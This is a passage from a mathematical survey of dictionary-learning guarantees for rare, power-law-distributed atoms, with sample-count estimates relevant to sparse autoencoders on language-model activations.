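When all atoms are equally common, p_j and p_i cancel in this comparison, so the relative error from atom j is the product of two small inner products. The terms with two atoms are small because p_jl is about k²/m², which is about k/m times p_i.

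The condition on pairs also protects against false atoms. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan point out that if a group of atoms nearly always occurs together, B can be close to rank one along the sum of the group. The algorithm would then accept a direction that matches no atom.

### A common atom at 0.1 and a rare one at one in ten million

The papers do not evaluate B under a power law, so this calculation from the formula is not a published theorem. Let d = 10,000, m = 100,000 and k = 10, with atoms pointing in random directions. Two such atoms have an inner product of about 0.01 in absolute value. An atom not in u has an inner product with u of about 0.03, because u is a sum of ten atoms with random signs. The product ⟨A_j, u⟩⟨A_j, v⟩ is therefore about 0.001 for an atom in neither sample.

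If all atoms are equally common, each has frequency 10⁻⁴, and the signal is also 10⁻⁴. An atom in neither sample then contributes an error of about 10⁻⁷. The largest individual errors, about 3% of the signal, come from atoms in just one of the two samples.

If the shared atom instead has frequency 10⁻⁷ and some other atom has frequency 0.1, the signal falls to 10⁻⁷. The frequent atom's error is 0.1 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁴, a thousand times the signal. If the frequent atom is in u but not in v, its error is about 0.003, or 30,000 times the signal. Two independent atoms with frequency 0.1 each are active together in 1% of samples, and their joint terms add errors of about 10⁻⁵, still a hundred times the signal.

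These figures describe the exact expectation B, so more samples only bring the measured average closer to B, which points towards the common atom. The algorithm would then return that atom, which it can easily find from other pairs. If several common atoms contribute similar amounts, B is not close to rank one, and the algorithm discards the pair. In both cases the rare atom is missing from the output, even though both starting samples contain it.

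A higher dimension would reduce the error, but not enough to matter here. With k = 10, d would have to reach 10 million, compared with 768 in GPT-2 small, for the common atom's error to fall to the size of the rare atom's signal. The proof needs the error to be much smaller than the signal.

Trying more pairs helps only if there are very few common atoms. The product ⟨A_j, u⟩⟨A_j, v⟩ is random, and for about 1 pair in 200 it is small enough to bring one common atom's error below 10⁻⁷. With five atoms of frequency 0.1, all five products would have to be that small, which happens for only about 3 pairs in a trillion, and the pair must also share the rare atom.

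Fixing more samples is more promising. Suppose the algorithm uses six fixed samples that all contain the rare atom, and weights each y by its inner products with all six. The signal is still about 10⁻⁷, but the common atom's error is multiplied by six small inner products instead of two, and falls to about 10⁻¹⁰. So a higher moment can in principle pick out an atom that the statistic with two fixed samples cannot. But six such samples are much harder to find than two. Only about 1 random pair in 10¹⁴ has the rare atom in both samples, and only about 1 random set of six in 10⁴² has it in all six. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan, who use several fixed samples for a different purpose, also find that some other error terms become relatively larger as the number of fixed samples grows.

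Their own proof bounds the error relative to the largest frequency, p_max, instead of p_i, so this step finds only atoms that are nearly as common as the most common one. The algorithm needs a further stage to find the rest. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, also find that the most common atoms come first, but their result concerns near-optimal dictionaries with too few columns and does not provide an algorithm.

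The statistic with two fixed samples still works when atom frequencies are somewhat unequal. The relative error from atom j is about (p_j/p_i) × kμ²/d, so p_max/p_i must be well below d/(kμ²), which is about 1,000 in the example. If the frequencies follow Zipf's law, the method would at best recover the few hundred most common of the 100,000 atoms. As k approaches √d, this bound falls to roughly √d, or 100.

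Barak, Kelner and Steurer's method probably has a similar limit. It reduces dictionary learning to decomposing a tensor, a many-dimensional table of moments. With ±1 coefficients, atom i's term in that tensor has weight p_i, so an error that is small relative to a common atom's term may be large relative to a rare atom's.

### Counting common neighbors

*New Algorithms* compares samples directly instead of averaging them. It draws an edge between two samples when their inner product exceeds 1/2 in absolute value. Under the theorem's conditions, an edge almost always means that the two samples share an atom. It is harder to tell whether three samples all share the same atom, so the algorithm counts how many other samples have edges to all three.

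If the three samples share an atom, a new sample has edges to all of them with probability at least k/(2m), mainly because it may contain the same atom. If no atom is common to all three, a new sample can still have edges to all of them by sharing different atoms with different samples. The proof bounds the probability of this false match by

k⁶/m³ + 3k³(a + b + c)/m²,

where a, b and c are the numbers of atoms shared by each pair. With m = 100,000, k = 10 and one atom shared by one pair, the bound is about 3 × 10⁻⁷, while a true match has probability at least 5 × 10⁻⁵. The algorithm accepts three samples as a match if at least a fraction k/(10m) of all samples, here 10⁻⁵, have edges to all three.

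This single cut-off works only if atoms are used about equally often. If three samples share a rare atom but no common ones, their shared neighbors make up a fraction of the data of about p_i, the rare atom's frequency. An atom with less than a tenth of the average frequency therefore falls below the cut-off, and one with frequency 10⁻⁷ falls short by a factor of 100. More samples make the count more precise but don't change the fraction.

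A lower cut-off would not solve this, because common atoms produce far more false matches than the bound allows. Suppose two of the three samples share an atom of frequency 0.1, while the third contains a different atom of frequency 0.1. If the two atoms are independent, 1% of all samples contain both, and most of these have edges to all three samples. This fraction is 100,000 times what the rare atom produces, so any cut-off low enough to accept the rare atom would accept these false matches too.

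The search for clusters also depends on atoms being used about equally. The algorithm draws about m log² m random edges, which is enough under the theorem's assumptions because a random edge identifies any given atom with probability of order 1/m. If atoms are independent and atom i has frequency p_i, two random samples share it with probability p_i². They are then 10¹² times as likely to share an atom of frequency 0.1 as one of frequency 10⁻⁷. Drawing more edges would take longer but would eventually find one for the rare atom. The algorithm would still have to pass the test on common neighbors.

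### Square dictionaries and the sparsest rows

The proof in *Exact Recovery* also fails when frequencies are unequal, but here the common atoms are harder to recover. The columns of the matrix Y are the N samples, and the columns of X are their coefficients, so Y = AX. Row i of X lists the coefficients of atom i in every sample. Because A is square and invertible, the rows of X are linear combinations of the rows of Y. The algorithm looks for them by searching for linear combinations that give sparse vectors.

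When atoms are used equally often, each row of X has about θN non-zero entries. The proof shows that, with high probability, no row has more than (10/9)θN, while every combination of two or more rows has more than (11/9)θN. The true rows are therefore the sparsest available, and any other factorization has at least one row with more non-zero entries than every row of X.

This uniqueness result fails for three atoms with frequencies 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01. If we replace the second row of X with the sum of the second and third rows, and the atom A_3 with A_3 − A_2, the product AX is unchanged, so the new factorization fits the data exactly. The new row has about 0.02N non-zero entries, and the fullest row is still the first, with 0.1N, so the false dictionary passes the theorem's test. Counting the non-zero entries in all rows would reject it, because the false factorization has about 0.13N and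 the true one has 0.12N. Here unequal frequencies invalidate the theorem as stated, but not the general idea of looking for sparse rows.

To search efficiently, the algorithm chooses a sample r and finds the weights w that minimize ‖wᵀY‖₁ subject to rᵀw = 1. If c_j is the coefficient of atom j in that sample, the objective for returning row j is roughly proportional to p_j/|c_j|. With equal frequencies, the atom with the largest coefficient gives the smallest objective. With unequal frequencies, a small p_j also lowers the objective, which favors rare atoms, so the algorithm may miss the most common ones. This argument compares only the leading terms of the objective and is not a proof. The theorem also requires θ to be below a constant times 1/√(d log d), which is about 0.003 for d = 10,000, so an atom of frequency 0.1 probably violates its sparsity condition.

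Unequal frequencies therefore don't always drown out rare atoms. Whether they do depends on the quantity that the algorithm computes. But this method needs A to be invertible, so it cannot recover an overcomplete dictionary.

### Where more samples are enough

Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan give each atom frequency k/m in their random model so that it appears often enough. *Exact Recovery* notes that if each atom has frequency θ, it takes about (1/θ) log d samples for every atom to appear. When a proof assumes equal frequencies only to ensure that atoms appear often enough, it can assume a lower bound on p_min instead, though it then needs more samples.

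When refining a good starting guess, a rare atom mostly just needs more data. In Chatterji and Bartlett's algorithm, the update for atom j is an average in which every term contains the estimated coefficient x_j, so samples where the algorithm finds atom j inactive contribute nothing. Common atoms interfere only in samples where they occur together with atom j. If atoms occur independently, an atom of frequency 0.1 occurs in 10% of those samples whether atom j is common or rare. The signal and the interference therefore both shrink in proportion to atom j's frequency p_j, and their ratio does not get worse. The random error grows because fewer samples contribute, but more data reduces it.

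Their proof still fails as written, because it uses the same step size η, between 3m/(4k) and m/k, for all atoms. To a first approximation, each round multiplies the error in atom j by 1 − ηp_j. When p_j = k/m, this factor is between 0 and 1/4, which leaves room in the proof for the other errors. If k/m = 10⁻⁴, the step size is at least 7,500. For an atom of frequency 0.1, each round would then multiply the size of the error by at least 700, while for an atom of frequency 10⁻⁷ the error would shrink by only about 0.1%.

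A smaller step size makes the common atom stable but slows the rare one. The step size would have to be below 20, and the rare atom's error would then shrink by at most 2 parts in a million per round. Reducing that error a hundredfold would take more than two million rounds, each with fresh samples. A separate step size for each atom avoids this. In the updates that Ruetz and Schnass analyze, any frequency factor multiplies a whole column, so rescaling the column to length 1 removes the factor.

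Testing a candidate atom also depends on how often the atom is used. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan take the inner product of the candidate with many samples. If the candidate is close to atom j and the coefficients are ±1, the absolute values of these inner products cluster near 0 and 1, with about a fraction p_j of them near 1. For a rarer atom, the test needs a lower cut-off for that fraction and more samples to measure it.

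Both the refinement and the check start from a vector close to the rare atom. For overcomplete dictionaries, the moment statistic and the count of common neighbors are supposed to supply that vector. In the example with frequencies of 0.1 and 10⁻⁷, neither supplies it, however many samples the algorithm receives.

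## How much data does a rare atom need?

Even when common atoms don't cause errors, a method needs enough samples in which the rare atom is active. The number depends on the atom's frequency, the accuracy required, the noise, and how much of the dictionary is already known.

In a dictionary of m = 1,000,000 atoms with exactly k = 5 active in every sample, uniform use gives every atom a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Under a power law, the i-th most common atom has frequency p_i = c·i^(−s), where the constant c makes the frequencies add up to 5. Zipf's law (s = 1) gives c = 0.347, and the rarest atom has frequency 3.5 × 10⁻⁷. An exponent of 1.2 gives c = 0.948, and the rarest atom has frequency 6.0 × 10⁻⁸. The example uses a small k because with k = 6 and s = 1.2 the most common atom would need a probability above 1.

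### Waiting for an atom to appear

An atom of frequency p appears once in 1/p samples on average. The probability that N independent samples all lack it is (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). To bring this below η, it is enough to take

N = ln(1/η)/p.

For all m atoms together, the probability that at least one is missing is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, and each of those is at most e^(−p_min·N). So every atom appears with probability at least 1 − η if

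N = ln(m/η)/p_min.

This is the coupon-collector problem, in which someone buys packets until they own every card in a set. In the example with η = 0.01, the bound is 3.7 million samples under uniform use, 53 million under Zipf's law and 308 million for s = 1.2. The bound treats every atom as if it were as rare as the rarest. Summing the actual probabilities gives 45 million for Zipf's law and 257 million for s = 1.2, so the bound is about 20% too high in these two cases.

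Unequal frequencies always lengthen the wait. *Optimization results for a generalized coupon collector problem* (Anceaume, Busnel and colleagues, 2015) proves that the time to collect a given number of different coupons is shortest when all coupons are equally likely. It also finds that, if no probability may fall below a fixed minimum, collection is slowest when all coupons but one have that minimum probability. Some distributions therefore come close to needing the factor ln(m/η), so it is not just slack in the proof. These results assume that coupons are drawn one at a time, but each sample here contains five different atoms. *A note on the coupon* (2012) fits the example more closely because it derives the expected waiting time for coupons that arrive in groups of constant size with unequal probabilities.

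If an atom never appears in the samples, its direction has no effect on them, so no method can learn it from the data. A random guess in high dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the true atom, so its error is about 1.41.

The exception is a dictionary whose atoms constrain each other. If the atoms of a square dictionary are all perpendicular, any d − 1 of them determine the last one up to sign. In a Kronecker-structured dictionary, which suits data in the form of tables, each atom is a product of one column from each of several smaller matrices, so a missing atom can share all its parts with atoms that do appear. *Minimax Lower Bounds on Dictionary Learning for Tensor Data* (2016) proves a lower bound on the number of samples for such dictionaries that is, up to constants, the total number of entries in the small matrices instead of the md entries of the full dictionary. With d = 10,000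 and m = 1,000,000, two 100 by 1,000 matrices have 200,000 entries in total, while the full dictionary has 10 billion. Such structure would help greatly with rare features, but superposition alone gives no reason to expect it in a language model.

### How many appearances are enough

In the plane example with one active atom per sample, a single appearance fixes the atom. With more active atoms, each appearance also contains its companions. Suppose an observer knows which samples contain atom i and with which sign. All coefficients are +1 or −1 with independent random signs, and there is no noise. Multiplying each of these r samples by the sign of atom i and averaging gives

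A_i + (1/r) Σ_n e_n,

where e_n is the sum of the other k − 1 atoms in sample n, with random signs. Its squared length is k − 1 on average. Averaging r independent terms of this kind divides the expected squared length by r, so the error is about √((k − 1)/r), or roughly √(k/r). An accuracy of δ takes about k/δ² appearances, and therefore about

N = k/(pδ²)

samples. In the example, four companions and δ = 0.1 give r = 400.

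*On the Minimax Risk of Dictionary Learning* (Jung, Eldar and Görtz, 2015) analyzes an averaging method of this kind, assuming that atoms are used uniformly but not that the observer knows the supports. The dictionary is square and close to the identity matrix, so each large entry of a sample reveals an active atom and its sign. Without noise, the paper's upper bound on the total squared error works out to about 4k/r per atom, which has the same form as the estimate above but a larger constant.

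The table gives sample counts for the example. The last row anticipates a calculation below.

| | Uniform use | s = 1 | s = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the rarest atom | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Samples per appearance of the rarest atom | 200,000 | 2.9 million | 17 million |
| Samples for a 99% chance of seeing the rarest atom | 0.9 million | 13 million | 77 million |
| Samples for a 99% chance of seeing all atoms (simple bound) | 3.7 million | 53 million | 308 million |
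| Samples for 400 average appearances of the rarest atom | 80 million | 1.15 billion | 6.7 billion |
| Atoms with at least 400 expected appearances in 500 million samples | 1,000,000 | 430,000 | 115,000 |

These counts depend on how p_min compares with the average frequency, not with p_max. Under Zipf's law, the most common atom is a million times as frequent as the rarest, yet the rarest needs only 14 times as many samples as it would under uniform use, and this factor grows only as ln m. For s = 1.2, the factor is 84 and grows as m^0.2, so having a hundred times as many atoms would multiply it by about 2.5. Sample size alone is therefore a much smaller problem than interference in the moment statistic, which depends on p_max/p_min.

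The count of 400 is an average, so an atom with that expected count appears fewer than 400 times about half the time. In the uniform case, ensuring with 99% probability that every atom appears at least 400 times takes about a third more samples. The logarithm in the coupon-collector bound therefore matters a lot when one appearance is enough, but much less when each atom needs hundreds.

A larger k would barely change the number of samples that averaging needs. It raises every frequency and the number of companions by nearly the same factor, and the two effects cancel in k/(pδ²). The required accuracy matters much more. An error of 0.1 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.995, but SAE experiments often count a cosine of 0.8 as a match, which averaging reaches after about 7 appearances.

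### Subtracting the atoms already known

Averaging treats the companions as noise, although they are also atoms that a method can learn. The figure k/(pδ²) is therefore the sample count for averaging, not a lower bound for all methods. If the observer knows the other atoms and their coefficients exactly, subtracting them from a single noiseless sample leaves atom i, up to sign.

Two appearances are enough even when the coefficients are unknown. Atom i lies in the five-dimensional space spanned by the first sample and the four known atoms that appear with it. If four different known atoms appear with it in the second sample, it also lies in the space spanned by that sample and those atoms. In high dimensions, the two spaces normally meet in a single line, which gives the atom's direction.

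In practice, the estimates of the companions also have errors. Suppose each has an independent error of 0.1. Subtracting four of them leaves an error of about 0.2, and averaging over four appearances reduces it to about 0.1. Plain averaging needs 400 appearances to reach the same accuracy. Under Zipf's law, the rarest atom would then need about 12 million samples instead of 1.15 billion.

A power law even helps in learning a rare atom, because most of the atoms that appear with it are common. Under Zipf's law, the 1,000 most common atoms account for 52% of all activations, and a method can estimate them accurately long before it has many examples of the rarest atoms. If all atoms were used equally often, the accompanying atoms would be as hard to learn as the atom itself. The power law's advantage assumes that the method has already identified which samples contain the unknown atom.

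Results for noiseless data confirm that the factor 1/δ² can be avoided. As Jung and colleagues recount, *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* shows that on the order of d log d samples determine a square dictionary exactly. Each atom then appears on the order of k log d times, and this number doesn't grow as the required error shrinks. Even if X were known, solving the linear equations Y = AX for A would still take about m samples, because with fewer there would be more unknowns than equations. In the example, the coupon-collector requirement is already higher than that.

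Recovering a rare atom also depends on which other atoms it appears with. Suppose A_1 and A_2 are perpendicular and always occur together, with independent signs. Their contribution to a sample is ±(A_1 + A_2) or ±(A_1 − A_2). A dictionary that replaces them with (A_1 + A_2)/√2 and (A_1 − A_2)/√2 fits the data equally well and uses only one of the two per sample. No number of appearances is enough to identify the true pair, and a search for sparse codes would select the false one.

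Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan give a condition that rules out such cases. For dictionaries that satisfy a restricted isometry property, polynomially many samples suffice if every set of three atoms occurs together in at least a small fraction of the samples. They also construct an example in which every pair occurs together and the dictionary is still not unique. Meeting their condition takes many samples when atoms are rare. If atoms occur independently under Zipf's law, the three rarest occur together about once in 10¹⁹ samples. The sample count in Ruetz and Schnass's guarantee also scales as 1/p_min³, a rate they call too pessimistic. The three-atom condition is sufficient but not necessary, since recovery is easy in the plane example with k = 1, where no two atoms ever occur together.

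The companions also stop canceling if all coefficients are positive, as in an SAE's codes, instead of having random signs. Subtracting the average of all samples removes companions that occur independently of the rare atom, but one that is more common when the rare atom is active leaves a fixed error. For example, a feature for a French town would occur mostly in French text, so the average for the town feature would still contain part of the feature for French, however large the sample.

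### Lower bounds for any method

With noise, there is a real lower limit on the number of appearances. Suppose the noise has variance σ² in each of the d coordinates, and the observer knows everything except atom i. Each appearance then yields one noisy copy of the atom. Averaging r copies leaves a squared error of about dσ²/r, and by a standard result in estimation theory no method does substantially better in the worst case. The number of samples must therefore be at least about

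N = dσ²/(pδ²).

This argument applies to one atom at a time, so it holds for any frequencies. When the noise is as strong as the signal, dσ² equals k, and the bound matches the number of samples plain averaging needs. When the noise is weak, the bound is far lower, and subtracting the companions could save most of the samples.

Jung and colleagues prove lower bounds on the error in estimating the whole dictionary. The bounds apply to the minimax risk, the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve, whatever its running time. They construct a large set of dictionaries that are well separated but produce similar data. An accurate estimator could tell which of them generated the samples, but Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, limits how often any method can do so when the samples contain too little information about the dictionary. To simplify the calculation, they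 assume that the estimator also sees the coefficients. The bound still holds when the coefficients are hidden, because removing information cannot make estimation easier.

Their most general theorem requires only that the coefficients have mean zero and a finite covariance matrix Σ. For large N, it states that the total squared error over all atoms is at least

(1/320) · σ²/(N‖Σ‖) · (m(d − 1)/10 − 1),

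where ‖Σ‖ is the largest eigenvalue of Σ. Under uniform use with ±1 coefficients, this is about dσ²/(3,200·r) per atom on average. It has the same form as the one-atom argument, with a much smaller constant that owes something to the proof technique.

The theorem allows unequal frequencies but gives little information about rare atoms. With independent signs, the eigenvalues of Σ are the frequencies p_i, so ‖Σ‖ is p_max, and the bound is the same as if every atom were as common as the most common one. In the Zipf example, the bound understates the data needed for the rarest atom by a factor of a million, in addition to the effect of the small constant.

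The two sharper results in the same paper assume uniform supports, as does the earlier bound in *Performance Limits of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Coding* (Jung, Eldar and Görtz, 2014). That bound doesn't require an incoherent dictionary and holds even for an observer who knows every support, but it lacks the factor d, so it is weaker in high dimensions.

Because these papers measure the error summed over the dictionary, they report that the number of samples N must grow as m². At a fixed signal-to-noise ratio, estimating each atom to a fixed accuracy needs a number of samples proportional to m. Keeping the sum of the squared errors over all m atoms fixed requires each squared error to shrink as 1/m, which adds another factor of m.

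The one-atom argument suggests the form of a bound for unequal frequencies. Averaging dσ²/(Np_i) over all atoms gives a mean squared error proportional to the average of 1/p_i. In the example, this average is 7 times as large under Zipf's law as it is with equal frequencies, and 38 times as large for s = 1.2. Most of the increase comes from the rarer half of the dictionary.

### The number of atoms a data set reveals

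Partial recovery requires a different calculation: how many atoms appear often enough in a data set of fixed size? An atom of frequency p appears about Np times, and *On nested infinite occupancy scheme in random environment* (2018) uses the same fact to relate counts to a threshold on probability. Under a power law, atom i reaches r expected appearances if c·i^(−s)·N ≥ r. The number of such atoms is therefore about

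(cN/r)^(1/s),

up to the limit of m. It grows with data as (N/r)^(1/s).

With N = 500 million and r = 400, this gives about 430,000 atoms for s = 1 and 115,000 for s = 1.2. Under uniform use, every atom would appear about 2,500 times. The data almost certainly contain every atom in all three cases, since even the rarest atom for s = 1.2 appears about 30 times on average. But for s = 1 and s = 1.2, most atoms appear too rarely for averaging to reach an error of 0.1. Nearly all of them would meet the looser standard of a cosine of 0.8.

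The atoms below the threshold contribute little to the data. For s = 1.2, the 885,000 atoms with fewer than 400 expected appearances make up 3% of all activations. For s = 1, the 570,000 atoms below the threshold make up 6%. A dictionary without these atoms could still reconstruct the samples well.

Doubling the data doubles the number of atoms above the threshold when s = 1, but multiplies it by only 1.78 when s = 1.2. Halving the permitted error quadruples r, which cuts the number to about 109,000 for s = 1 and 36,000 for s = 1.2.

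The same mathematics describes balls thrown at random into an infinite row of boxes with unequal probabilities, known as Karlin's urn scheme. Boxes correspond to atoms and balls to activations. Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman (2007), in *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes*, survey what mathematicians have proved about it. For s > 1, summing their formula for boxes with exactly r balls gives the number with at least r:

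(cN)^(1/s) · Γ(r − 1/s)/Γ(r),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large r, the ratio of gamma functions approaches r^(−1/s), which gives the threshold formula. With s = 1.2 and r = 400, the two agree to within 0.2%. For r = 1, the threshold formula is too low by a factor of 5.6, because a large number of very rare boxes each have a small chance of receiving a ball. In an infinite dictionary with this exponent, about 83% of the atoms seen so far would have appeared exactly once. A count of atoms seen at least once thus greatly overstates how many a method could learn accurately.

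Heaps' law describes the corresponding pattern in texts, where the number of different words grows as a power of the text's length, with an exponent below 1. Lü, Zhang and Zhou (2010), in *Zipf's Law Leads to Heaps' Law*, derive it from Zipf's law without assuming a particular model of how texts arise. In very long texts, the exponent is 1/s when s is above 1, as in the threshold formula. When s = 1, the number of different words V in a text of t words satisfies V ln V = t, so growth is slightly slower than linear. For texts of realistic length and s near 1, the apparent exponent is noticeably smaller than the limiting value. Their numerical solution was more accurate than the rule 1/s in 34 of 35 data sets, which included books, journal keywords and citations.

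Papers disagree about how well Heaps' law fits real data. *Zipf's Law Leads to Heaps' Law* treats a power law as a good approximation, but *Log-log Convexity of Type-Token Growth in Zipf's Systems* (2014) argues that real growth curves don't follow a power law even roughly. It also shows that a careful definition of Zipf's law contradicts Heaps' law in random systems. If features behave like words, this disagreement is a reason not to extrapolate from the number of features found in a small data set to the number in a much larger one.

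Dictionary size matters as much as the exponent. In 8 billion samples, the number Bricken and colleagues used, the rarest atom in the example with s = 1.2 would appear about 480 times. If the dictionary had 100 million atoms instead of one million, with the same k and exponent, the rarest atom would appear fewer than two times on average.

### Tokens that come in bursts

All these counts assume independent samples, but neighboring tokens come from the same document. A rare topic may be absent from thousands of documents and then recur throughout one article. Lü and colleagues mention this burstiness as one possible reason vocabulary grows more slowly than text. A feature that behaves this way provides fewer independent samples than active tokens.

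Suppose that each burst contains b active tokens and that bursts occur independently. The expected number of bursts in N tokens is Np/b, so it takes b times as many tokens to be equally sure of seeing the feature as it would if its appearances were independent. In the example with s = 1.2, the rarest atom has 30 expected appearances in 500 million tokens. If b = 15, it has two expected bursts and is missing with probability 14%. About 33,000 of the million atoms would be missing from the data, whereas independent samples would almost certainly contain them all.

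Bursts also make averaging less effective, because tokens in one article share many other features, such as its language, subject and style. Let ρ be the correlation between the interference in two tokens of the same burst. The squared error after r appearances is then about

((k − 1)/r) · (1 + (b − 1)ρ).

With b = 15 and ρ = 0.5, the second factor is 8. The 400 appearances are then equivalent to 50 independent ones, and the error rises from 0.1 to 0.28. These values of b and ρ are illustrative, and both surely vary between features. A feature for a common punctuation mark should be much less bursty than one for an obscure historical event.

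The same problem affects measurements of latent frequency. If a latent never fires over 100,000 tokens, the upper limit on its frequency is about 3 in 100,000, assuming the tokens are independent. If the latent fires in bursts of 15, the limit rises to about 45 in 100,000. Shuffling the tokens before training an SAE doesn't change the number of documents they come from. For a fixed number of tokens, using more documents and taking fewer tokens from each would provide more independent examples of a rare topic.

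## What has been proved for atoms used at unequal rates?

The sample counts above assume a method that can learn a rare atom once the data contain enough examples of it. Most of the earlier theorems guarantee such a method only when all atoms are used equally often. Ruetz and Schnass prove that two popular algorithms converge even when frequencies differ greatly, if they start from a good enough guess. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan's algorithm needs no starting guess and allows almost arbitrary supports, but a small share of the samples must have supports drawn roughly uniformly.

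### Supports with unequal frequencies

In Ruetz and Schnass's model, each of the m atoms has a biased coin that lands heads with probability w_i, and the w_i add up to k. All m coins are tossed again and again until exactly k land heads, and the atoms with those k coins form the support. Statisticians call this rejective sampling.

The activation frequency p_i differs from w_i because the procedure discards some outcomes. For example, when k = 1 and the w_i are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the frequencies are about 0.60, 0.26 and 0.15. The theorem requires every w_i to be at most 1/6, which keeps p_i between 5/6 of w_i and twice w_i.

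The coefficients have independent random signs and sizes between two positive bounds, and there is no noise. Frequencies can differ by any factor below the limit on w_i, but the atoms must still be nearly independent. Under rejective sampling, two atoms never occur together more often than independent atoms with the same frequencies would. A feature for a French town and a feature for French text do occur together more often than that, however common or rare they are.

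### One round of each algorithm

Both algorithms alternate between estimating codes and updating atoms. Â denotes the current guess at the dictionary. To estimate the code for a sample y, the algorithm selects the k columns of Â whose inner products with y are largest in absolute value, fits their coefficients by least squares, and sets all other coefficients to zero. This step is called thresholding. The resulting codes form the matrix X̂.

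The Method of Optimal Directions (MOD) then finds the matrix that best reconstructs the samples Y from these codes:

Y X̂ᵀ (X̂X̂ᵀ)⁻¹.

Online Dictionary Learning (ODL) takes a single step towards a better fit, with a separate step size for each atom. Up to the length of each column, its update is

Y X̂ᵀ − Â (X̂X̂ᵀ − diag(X̂X̂ᵀ)),

where diag keeps only the diagonal entries. Both algorithms finish the round by rescaling every column to length 1.

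Written out for a single atom, column i of the ODL update is

Σ_n x̂_in (y_n − Σ_{j≠i} x̂_jn Â_j),

where x̂_in is the estimated coefficient of atom i in sample n. In each sample where the algorithm finds atom i active, it subtracts its estimate of the other active atoms and adds up what is left. This is the idea of subtracting known atoms, applied with imperfect estimates of all of them.

### Why the frequency cancels

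Suppose that the coefficients are ±1, that thresholding finds the right supports, and that the active columns of Â are nearly perpendicular. Let α_i be the inner product of Â_i with the true atom A_i, so that α_i = 1 for a perfect guess. The estimated coefficient of atom i is then about α_i x_i. Products of coefficients from two different atoms average to zero because their signs are independent. With many samples,

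XX̂ᵀ/N ≈ diag(p_i α_i) and X̂X̂ᵀ/N ≈ diag(p_i α_i²),

where diag now stands for the diagonal matrix with these entries. Since Y = AX, column i of the ODL update, divided by N, is about p_i α_i A_i. For MOD, the frequency cancels in the matrix inverse, and column i is about A_i/α_i. Both are multiples of the true atom, so rescaling gives approximately A_i. In ODL, the column for an atom of frequency 10⁻⁷ is a million times shorter than the column for an atom of frequency 0.1, but it can point in the right direction just as accurately.

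The moment statistic lacks this property because it adds all atoms into a single matrix, whereas MOD and ODL give each atom its own column. In MOD and ODL, as in Chatterji and Bartlett's algorithm, common atoms interfere with the rare one only in the samples they share with it, as long as thresholding works.

Errors in thresholding are more dangerous. Under Zipf's law in the running example, the rarest atom appears once in 2.9 million samples. If the algorithm also found it by mistake in one sample in a million, the false appearances would outnumber the true ones by about three to one. The proof therefore requires such mistakes to be much rarer than the rarest atom. The probability of a mistake falls exponentially as the atoms become more incoherent, so p_min enters the conditions on the dictionary only through a logarithm.

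### The convergence theorem

Besides the limit on w_i, the theorem has three conditions, stated here without constants and with log m in place of a longer logarithm that also contains k, 1/p_min and 1/δ. Let D be the diagonal matrix with entries √p_i.

- **Incoherence:** the inner product of any two atoms is at most of order 1/log m in absolute value.
- **Weighted norm:** the largest singular value of AD, written ‖AD‖, is at most of order 1/√(log m).
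- **Starting guess:** every column of Â is within order 1/log m of its atom, and ‖(Â − A)D‖ is equally small. Alternatively, Â itself satisfies the incoherence and weighted-norm conditions, and each column's inner product with its own atom exceeds every inner product with a different atom by a factor of order log m.

Each round on fresh samples then cuts the error by at least a quarter, until the error reaches the target δ. A hundredfold reduction takes at most about 16 rounds.

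The alternative condition on the starting guess allows large errors as long as each column clearly belongs to one atom. With a million atoms, log m is about 14. Ignoring constants, a column could then have an inner product of only 0.3 with its own atom, an error of about 1.18, if its inner products with all other atoms were below about 0.02. Ruetz and Schnass note that some well-behaved starting guesses lead both algorithms to a wrong dictionary, so they doubt that the condition can be removed entirely for overcomplete dictionaries.

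Even the stricter version is looser than earlier requirements. A theorem about MOD by Agarwal and co-authors, for example, requires a starting error of at most order 1/k². With k = 50 active atoms, that is about 0.0004, compared with 0.07 for 1/log m.

However, the theorem doesn't provide the starting guess, and Ruetz and Schnass acknowledge that a random guess is unlikely to satisfy even the looser condition. The theorem supports refining a rare atom that is already roughly known. Finding one is still a problem, because the moment statistic and the count of common neighbors can both miss it.

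Even without noise, more data can't always reduce the error to zero, because the incoherence condition permits some supports whose atoms are nearly linearly dependent. These supports are unlikely, but thresholding fails on them.

### How the sample count depends on the rarest atom

Each round needs a number of fresh samples of order

N = log m/(p_min³ δ²).

Ruetz and Schnass expect that log m/(p_min^(3/2) δ) would suffice, and only m log m/δ under uniform use, but they prove neither bound. The table applies both rates to the running example with δ = 0.1, omitting constants. For comparison, the last row repeats the count for averaging when an observer knows which samples contain the atom.

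| | Uniform use | s = 1 | s = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven rate, log m/(p_min³ δ²) | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 3.3 × 10²² | 6.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Expected rate, log m/(p_min^(3/2) δ) | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ | 6.7 × 10¹¹ | 9.4 × 10¹² |
| Averaging with known supports | 8.0 × 10⁷ | 1.15 × 10⁹ | 6.7 × 10⁹ |

The exponent of p_min determines how much a power law increases the number of samples needed. Compared with uniform use, Zipf's law multiplies the averaging count by 14, the expected rate by 55 and the proven rate by about 3,000. For a power law with s = 1.2, the factors are 84, 760 and 580,000. Under Zipf's law, the expected rate requires about 80 times the 8 billion activation vectors that Bricken and colleagues used, and the proven rate requires far more samples than any dataset contains.

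The cube comes from a simplification in the proof. Ruetz and Schnass treat each sample's contribution to the update as a random matrix or vector and apply Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray from its expected value, given the variance and the largest possible contribution. Once the proof divides by the frequencies, it bounds each sample's contribution by a number ρ proportional to k²/p_min^(3/2).

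The proof then bounds the variance by ρ², as if every sample could contribute that much. Squaring ρ produces 1/p_min³. But only samples containing rare atoms can contribute very large amounts, and most samples contain none, so the true variance should be much smaller. Ruetz and Schnass suggest bounding it directly. If the variance were negligible, the inequality would require about ρ log m/δ samples, which depends on p_min and δ in the same way as the rate they expect.

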